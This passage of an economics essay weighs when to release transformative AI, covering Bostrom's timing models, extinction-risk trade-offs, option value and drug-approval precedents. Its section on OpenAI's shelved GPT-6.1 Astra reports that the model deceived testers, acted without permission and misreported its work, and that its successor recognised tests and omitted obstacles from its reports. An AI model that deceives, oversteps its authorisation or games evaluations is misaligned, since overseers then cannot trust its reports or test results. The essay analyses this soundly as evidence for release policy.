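Jones's planner can therefore give full weight to future generations and still accept a one-in-three chance that they will never exist. This is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because the two consider different choices. Bostrom's delay postpones a good future that people can still have later. In Jones's simple case, growth stops forever when the AI is switched off, so stopping early leaves every later generation poorer. A pause in real AI development would be closer to Bostrom's case, unless it became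 permanent. Houlden's extensions bring Jones's model closer to such a pause by adding growth from other sources and safety progress during the pause.

Jones also has a richer version of the model in which AI lowers mortality. Bostrom reports that this greatly increases the risk worth accepting, because the value of extra years of life diminishes more slowly than the value of extra consumption.

### *The Economics of p(doom)*

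Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, people keep control of important decisions, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI does not threaten human survival. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and growth reaches 5 to 40 percent, but humanity may die out. They calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, using values of ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent. They call 3 percent, which already accounts for population growth, a reasonable value.

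These are their results for growth of 30 percent. "Latest date" is the number of years until certain extinction that would leave the planner indifferent between the two futures. "Immediate risk" is the chance of extinction on the day of the takeover that would also leave the planner indifferent.

| ρ (percent) | Latest date, η = 1 | Immediate risk, η = 1 | Latest date, η = 1.5 | Immediate risk, η = 1.5 |
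|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 267 years | 88 percent | 3,567 years | 0.08 percent |
| 1 | 85 years | 69 percent | 613 years | 0.22 percent |
| 3 | 42 years | 45 percent | 196 years | 0.28 percent |
| 5 | 30 years | 34 percent | 118 years | 0.28 percent |

Growiec and Prettner prefer an η above 1. For an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 3 percent, their text gives the immediate risk as 0.0028 percent, but their table gives it as the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

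Discounting makes a distant extinction easier to accept in every case, but its effect on immediate risk depends on η. They write that a more patient population would accept more immediate risk, but this is true only in the columns where η is 1. In those columns, well-being has no ceiling, so the gap between fast and slow growth widens forever and patient people have more to gain. When η is 1.5, well-being has a ceiling that ordinary growth would approach anyway. AI only gets people there sooner, and patient people will not risk much for that. *Astronomical Waste* applies the same reasoning to settled stars instead of consumption.

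The tiny risks in the last column also depend on an assumption about how good life already is. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death, though the 47,000 may be an amount in dollars. With an η of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's example. Using six in their formula raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at a ρ of 3 percent, and to about 4 percent at a ρ of 0.2 percent. The claim that a sensible planner would refuse almost any gamble depends on those tiny risks, but their broader argument that reducing the risk is worth a great deal does not.

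They note that ρ may reflect several motives, including short-sightedness, fear of one's own death, fear of human extinction and a concern for fairness between generations. This makes their 3 percent hard to interpret. If part of it reflects fear that AI will end humanity, the calculation counts that danger twice, once in the survival probabilities and once in ρ. The second count has a perverse effect on the latest date, because someone who raises ρ from 1 to 3 percent out of fear of extinction will accept extinction after 42 years instead of insisting on 85.

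### Objections to counting only the living

One reader who discussed Bostrom's paper illustrated its 97 percent limit with a launch that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. If only life-years count, this massacre is therefore better than not launching, and equivalent to a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. But the gamble is worse to anyone who cares even a little about future generations, because the survivors of the massacre could have descendants. The reader concluded that if the massacre is horrible, so is the gamble.

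The objection also applies at lower risks. If launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, the best time to release under the model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The corresponding massacre would kill nearly a third of humanity.

Bostrom stressed how much the model leaves out, and he also gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technological progress continue. Second, the massacre would leave people with extremely unequal lives, even if everyone had the same chance of survival beforehand. The second reason is sound, since everyone shares one fate in the gamble, but it will not persuade someone who thinks extinction is worse than inequality. The first is weaker, because a company that launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone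 is doing more than letting progress continue.

The basic model does not postpone release for ever, although the same reader suspected it would. The reader's reasoning was that if the best wait is three years today, and next year's population has the same life expectancy, the best wait might be three years again. But launch risk will have fallen by next year, so the remaining wait will be two years. The worry is reasonable if the population changes. A government that always counts whoever is alive at the time will keep adding newborns, who can wait longer than the old people who have died. Broome's complaint about judging from a moving present applies to this view even when ρ is zero.

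In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's choice of a person-affecting perspective. He thinks Bostrom's statement that he is adopting this perspective works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as merely the output of a calculation. Haggstrom argues that someone who studies this perspective now and postpones the impersonal one is responsible for that priority, especially if misaligned AI arrives before the second study.

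Bostrom defended the restriction in the discussion of his paper. He noted that its title refers to existing people, that several of his earlier papers worked out the impersonal view, and that philosophers often explore what follows from a position without endorsing it. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on present comforts than on problems like nuclear waste. His critic agreed that governments do not weigh everyone equally, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

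Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, but he adds no such caveat to his comparison with heart surgery. A patient who dies on the operating table leaves the rest of humanity alive, so the comparison fits superintelligence only if later generations do not count. The same critic thought almost no reader would realise how much the conclusions depend on excluding later generations, and the comparison does make this easy to miss.

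Haggstrom's second complaint is that Bostrom counts well-being and ignores most of what people want. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others. A grandmother may want a later release for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. Haggstrom observes that this covers only living people. If someone wants humanity to continue, the unborn have no opposing wish to cancel that one. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people often answer questions about small risks inconsistently, but Bostrom has no direct evidence that people would accept the trade either.

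Haggstrom would require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. But waiting also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as a dying patient who votes for a launch and is outvoted. Still, most medical ethics gives some weight to the difference between failing to cure someone's disease and exposing healthy people to a new danger.

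### What a year of delay costs

Haggstrom feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei instead called for the industry to slow down and asked for "an extra year or two".

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year. If a successful release lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 6 million people a year would still die. On his assumptions, each year of delay would therefore lead to about 56 million avoidable deaths, or fewer if the treatments did not reach everyone.

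On a person-affecting view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the launch safe enough to save more people than die during the wait. Each percentage point cut from launch risk saves, on average, about 83 million people now alive. On an impersonal view, the deaths during the wait still count, but the chance of losing everyone who comes later outweighs them. Suppose the future would contain a trillion people. With an 80 percent chance of a successful launch and a 0.1 percent background risk, a year's wait loses about 0.8 billion of them on average, while cutting launch risk from 20 to 18 percent saves 20 billion.

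The next table shows how much launch risk would have to fall to justify waiting one more year, if that risk is now 20 percent. The rows for all generations assume a future incomparably better than the present.

| Whose benefits count | Fall needed in one year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People alive now, at today's death rate | 0.5 |
| People alive now, at the 2.5 percent death rate in Bostrom's model | 1.9 |
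| All generations, no pure time preference | 0.08 |
| All generations, ρ of 1 percent | 0.9 |
| All generations, ρ of 3 percent | 2.5 |

If safety research cuts launch risk by a tenth each year, the risk falls by 2 points in the first year. That is enough to justify a delay in every row except the last. A person who counts only the living can therefore support Amodei's request, but a person who counts everyone and discounts at 3 percent may have to oppose it.

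At lower levels of risk, the two views disagree even without a discount. With the same rate of safety progress and today's death rate, people who count only the living should stop waiting once launch risk falls to about 6 percent, while people who count all generations should keep waiting until it is just under 1 percent. Between those levels, another year of delay does the living more harm than good, so whether to wait depends on how much future generations matter.

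## Waiting in order to learn

All the release dates so far assume that launch risk falls at a known rate. Under that assumption, someone could choose a date today and never need to revise it. In practice nobody knows how dangerous a new technology is, and people often wait to find out. A surgeon who postpones an operation for a week to see a scan does not make the operation safer, but the scan may show that the patient doesn't need surgery.

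A discount rate cannot represent the gain from waiting to learn. It only lowers the weight on later outcomes, while new information can change the decision, as when the result of a scan changes what a surgeon does.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a society deciding whether to build on wild land. It can build now or later, but it cannot restore the wilderness afterward. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, building now has an added disadvantage, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

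The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible choices too often. Neither argument depends on a dislike of risk or implies that society should never act irreversibly. Losing the option to choose later counts against an irreversible choice, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that loss.

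Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of producing 50 units of well-being and a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of irreversible harm. A decisive test in t years will show which outcome to expect. Let D be the discount factor for year t.

Release now: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

Wait, then release only if it is safe: 0.8 × 50 × D = 40D

Waiting is better than releasing today whenever D is above one half. At 3 percent a year, that is true if the answer comes within about 23 years. If it comes in one year, waiting is worth 38.8, so the option value is 18.8. Henry's careless planner would still release today, because he would treat the technology as a sure gain of 20, which delay can only shrink.

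Suppose instead that people could reverse the harm at a cost of 10. Releasing now is then worth 40 − 2 = 38, and waiting is better only if the answer comes within about 1.7 years. In general, waiting is better when the share of the benefit lost to delay is smaller than the expected harm divided by the expected benefit, which is 20/40 when the harm is irreversible and 2/40 when it is reversible.

### What the 3 percent stands for

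The limit for the irreversible case is 23 years if the 3 percent represents either impatience or an unavoidable hazard, such as an asteroid that would make the technology irrelevant. Both favour an earlier release here, although they often favoured a later one in the timing model. The results differ because the prize in the timing model was centuries of later life, while here the prize and the loss are fixed amounts on the day of release.

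Waiting is more harmful when the technology could prevent a disaster. Suppose the disaster has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, and the technology would prevent it if safe but give no protection if harmful. A disaster during the wait would then destroy things people already have, as well as the chance to benefit from the technology.

| What the 3 percent stands for | Longest wait worth accepting |
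|---|---|
| Impatience | 23 years |
| Unavoidable hazard | 23 years |
| Avoidable hazard of a disaster that costs 50 | 10 years |
| Avoidable hazard of a disaster that costs 100 | 6 years |

The timing of the harm matters too. If the harm would come 20 years after release, discounting at 3 percent reduces it from 100 to 55, and the longest acceptable wait falls from 23 years to 11. This reduction is reasonable if the rate reflects an unavoidable hazard that may have killed the victims by then, but not if it reflects impatience, which does not make their suffering any less likely.

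### Imperfect tests

Few tests are decisive. In the next table, we assume that a test is equally accurate for safe and harmful versions of the technology, and that the planner releases the technology only if it passes.

| Accuracy of the test | Value of waiting, before discounting | Longest wait at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 40 | 23 years |
| 90 percent | 34 | 18 years |
| 70 percent | 22 | 3 years |
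| 67 percent | 20 | None |

A test has option value only if its result could change the decision. A test that is right two thirds of the time gives some information, but it isn't worth even a day's delay. If the technology failed the test, the expected harm from release would equal the expected benefit, so the planner would gain nothing by withholding the technology. If the test were any less accurate, she should release the technology whatever the result.

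### Harm that only use reveals

Some harms appear only when people use a technology. Delaying its release reveals nothing about those harms and turns an expected gain of 20 today into a smaller one later.

A limited release can sometimes solve this. Suppose a health service gives a drug to 5 percent of patients and learns within two years whether it is harmful. The trial is worth 5 percent of 20, or 1. The other 95 percent of patients then get the drug only if it is safe, which is worth about 36 today. The total is about 37, compared with 20 for giving the drug to everyone now.

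This works because a small trial can do only a small part of the harm. If limited use could cause all of it, as with an escaped virus or a superintelligence, the trial carries the full expected harm of 20 and its total value falls to about 18. Releasing to everyone at once would then be slightly better, so a gradual launch is not always the cautious choice.

A government can make developers pay for any harm their technology does instead of restricting it in advance. The economist Joshua Gans argues that after-the-fact rules, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. They suit the reversible case, in which a court can make a company pay the 10. They work much less well when the harm exceeds the company's assets, and not at all when it leaves nobody able to sue.

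### Adopting a technology sector by sector

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can use either an old technology or a more productive new one. Nobody knows whether the new technology can cause a disaster. If it can, the chance of a disaster is the same each year, and after one happens, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the new technology is safe.

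A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it gains now is worth more than the risk of getting stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, give the largest damage at which this is still true. In slightly simplified form, it is

1 + (r − n) × [(1 − Q)/x − Q/(r − o)].

The formula measures damage relative to what the new technology produces. Q is the old technology's productivity as a share of the new one's, r is the discount rate, and n and o are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies. x is the chance of getting stuck in the coming year, which falls as society becomes more confident.

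Suppose the old technology is 80 percent as productive as the new one, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the growth rates are 2 percent for the new technology and 1 percent for the old. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of being able to cause a disaster. If it can, the chance of a disaster each year is 5 percent, and half the sectors using the technology would get stuck. Today x is therefore 0.5 percent and the limit is 1.6, so sectors that would lose more than 1.6 times what the technology produces should wait. The limit rises to 2.6 after eight years without a disaster and to 4.3 after sixteen.

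The limit rises faster as time passes, which fits the paper's finding that the best adoption path is gradual and usually accelerates. The paper also finds that faster progress can justify slower adoption. In the example, raising the new technology's growth rate from 2 to 4 percent lowers today's limit from 1.6 to 1.2, because the damage grows along with productivity and a stuck sector suffers it forever. A higher discount rate raises the limit, to about 2 at a rate of 6 percent, because the extra output comes now and most of the damage would come later.

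In this formula, confidence grows at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. If society could learn only from use, the sectors that held back would slow the learning, and the case for caution would be weaker.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but usually isn't enough, because a failure would do much more damage in some sectors than in others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the tentative conclusion that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions in particular sectors, could work best.

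Rules can be hard to reverse too. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, or lose the chance to govern the technology at all if they act too late. It recommends that governments now build the capacity to regulate, which leaves them free to decide later whether to use it.

### Bostrom's phased pause

Another version of Bostrom's timing model includes the burst of safety research he expects once developers have a finished system. In one scenario the system is ready today, and safety progress then slows in four stages. The last column shows the result of applying the earlier timing rule to each stage, assuming a pure time preference of 3 percent, later life twice as good and no risk aversion.

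| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Release once risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 years | 70 percent | 3 percent |
| 2 | 1 year | 25 percent | 12 percent |
| 3 | 5 years | 5 percent | 37 percent |
| 4 | No end | 2 percent | 53 percent |

Bostrom adds moderate risk aversion and finds that the best pause is 3.6 months if launch risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when a stage does. If risk starts at 50 percent, for example, it falls to 26 percent after 1.3 years. At that level, waiting is better while research cuts the risk by a quarter each year, but launching is better once research slows to cutting it by 5 percent a year.

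Bostrom then lets the planner also speed up development. Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, risk starts at 20 percent, and research lowers it by 5 percent a year until then. Without faster development, the best plan is to launch after 5.8 years, when the risk is about 9.4 percent. A planner who could have the system today would launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of about 10.5 percent. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the planner develops the system quickly and then waits before launching it.

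The recommendation depends on the burst of progress in the first stage, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that skipping five years of preparation would not make the burst smaller, and that developers who rushed to build the system would then stop and study it. If they launched immediately instead, the risk would be 20 percent.

The discount rate matters more in this model if mortality is lower than it is today, because fewer people die during the wait and impatience for a better life becomes the main reason to hurry. Suppose other medicines had already lowered mortality to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a pure time preference of 3 percent and 14.9 years at 1.5 percent.

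### Bostrom's safety tests

In Bostrom's final model, unlike those discussed so far, the planner doesn't know the launch risk. When the system is ready, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40 percent risk fails the test 40 percent of the time.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. These tests are good at identifying very risky systems but poor at distinguishing between systems with similar risks. If the risk did not change between tests, a system with a 10 percent risk would pass five in a row 59 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would do so 33 percent of the time.

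When the planner can run tests, the best plan is a policy for whether to launch or keep waiting after each possible series of results, rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a planner who starts with the same doubts but has no tests.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Average launch risk without tests | Average launch risk with tests |
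|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now, third stage at 5 percent a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9 percent | 20.6 percent |
| Ready now, third stage at 10 percent a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4 percent | 16.9 percent |
| Ready in five years, research at 10 percent a year before then and in the third stage | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1 percent | 11.5 percent |

Tests lengthen the average wait in some scenarios and shorten it in others. In the second row they raise the average risk at launch, because the planner gives up a long precautionary pause when the results are good. Tests increase expected well-being in every scenario. The increase is at most 3.6 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are weak and infrequent.

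A planner who has to learn the risk still does worse than one who already knows it. In the first scenario, a system whose true risk is 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, although a planner who knew the risk would launch it immediately. A system whose risk starts at 99 percent launches after 8.9 years. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

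### Late and early approval of medicines

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades. Delaying approval can protect patients from a drug that does more harm than good, but if the drug is good, patients die whom it would have saved.

The best-known example of a delay preventing harm is the US review of thalidomide, a sedative. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company that wanted to sell it for more evidence that it was safe. Meanwhile, doctors in countries where it was already sold found that it caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The delay protected Americans because people elsewhere were taking the drug. If every country had waited, the harm might not have been discovered until one of them allowed the drug to be sold.

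Late approval has victims too, but they are harder to identify. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the extra caution prevented about 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. These are rough figures from a journal of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. The first range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on which drugs he counted.

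*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, provides a better test. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even under extreme assumptions, about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Much of the gain came from removing a delay that produced no new information, because the trials were already finished and awaiting review, so it is not evidence that regulators should ask for shorter trials.

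Deadlines may also have hurried some decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

A regulator can reverse an approval by withdrawing the drug, but the drug may do much of its harm before anyone notices. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was on the American market for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

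Stricter standards of evidence mean a longer wait because they need larger or longer trials. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), calculated the limit that would do patients the least expected harm, counting both useless drugs that pass and good drugs that fail. It was between about 24 and 28 percent for pancreatic cancer and between about 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

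Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, so patients lose little by trying a drug that may not work but a great deal if a good one comes too late. In the timing model, this danger of waiting is the avoidable hazard. A single standard of evidence for all diseases will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others, even if every regulator agrees on the discount rate.

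### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

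OpenAI changed its planned release date because of test results, as in Bostrom's policy. The results also contradict the simpler models, in which launch risk only falls. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its announcement described a new test in which that model never went beyond its authorised target, while an older model did so 48 percent of the time. Weeks later, the next version fell short on the same kind of behaviour.

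Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the original date. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a seven-week delay reduces the value of a benefit by only 0.4 percent. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they lost only the difference between the two versions. OpenAI's larger loss was probably commercial, since it competes closely with Anthropic. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if waiting meant a large loss.

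It is also unclear how much the next round of tests revealed. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

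In the earlier example, a test that catches 90 percent of harmful systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones is worth waiting up to 18 years for. If harmful systems recognise the test half the time and then behave well, it catches only 45 percent of them, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to about seven years. Developers would then gain more by improving the test than by running it again.

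### Postponing for ever

People can also put off a release again and again without learning anything. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate could explain the hesitation only if it were about 50 percent a minute. The swimmer gives special weight to the present moment, as people with falling discount rates do.

Suppose a launch would cause an immediate loss of 10 and bring later benefits of 15, and each year of waiting causes a loss of 1. A planner gives half weight to everything after the current year.

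Launch this year: −10 + 15/2 = −2.5

Launch next year: −1 + (−10 + 15)/2 = 1.5

She sincerely plans to launch next year, but when next year comes, the numbers are the same and she postpones again. After twenty years she has lost 20 and gained nothing. A planner who gave every year equal weight would have launched at the start. The immortal's wine at least improved each day, but nothing improves here. A constant rate of pure time preference can't produce this cycle, because it never makes people reverse a plan just because its date has arrived.

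Bostrom points out that the same thing can happen even when everyone is consistent, if the people in charge keep changing. Healthy 20-year-olds already have the low death rate that he expects after a successful launch. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, then under the timing rule they should wait until they are older. A committee that always consisted of healthy 20-year-olds would never launch, although each member would expect to want a launch eventually.

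Competition usually prevents endless delay. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause loses its purpose once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a strictly enforced international ban could last indefinitely, because no work would continue anywhere else. Bostrom therefore worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the release date.

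Such a body could limit the danger by announcing in advance which test results would lead to a release and which would prolong the wait. It could still change its mind, but it would have to justify the change with something it had learned.
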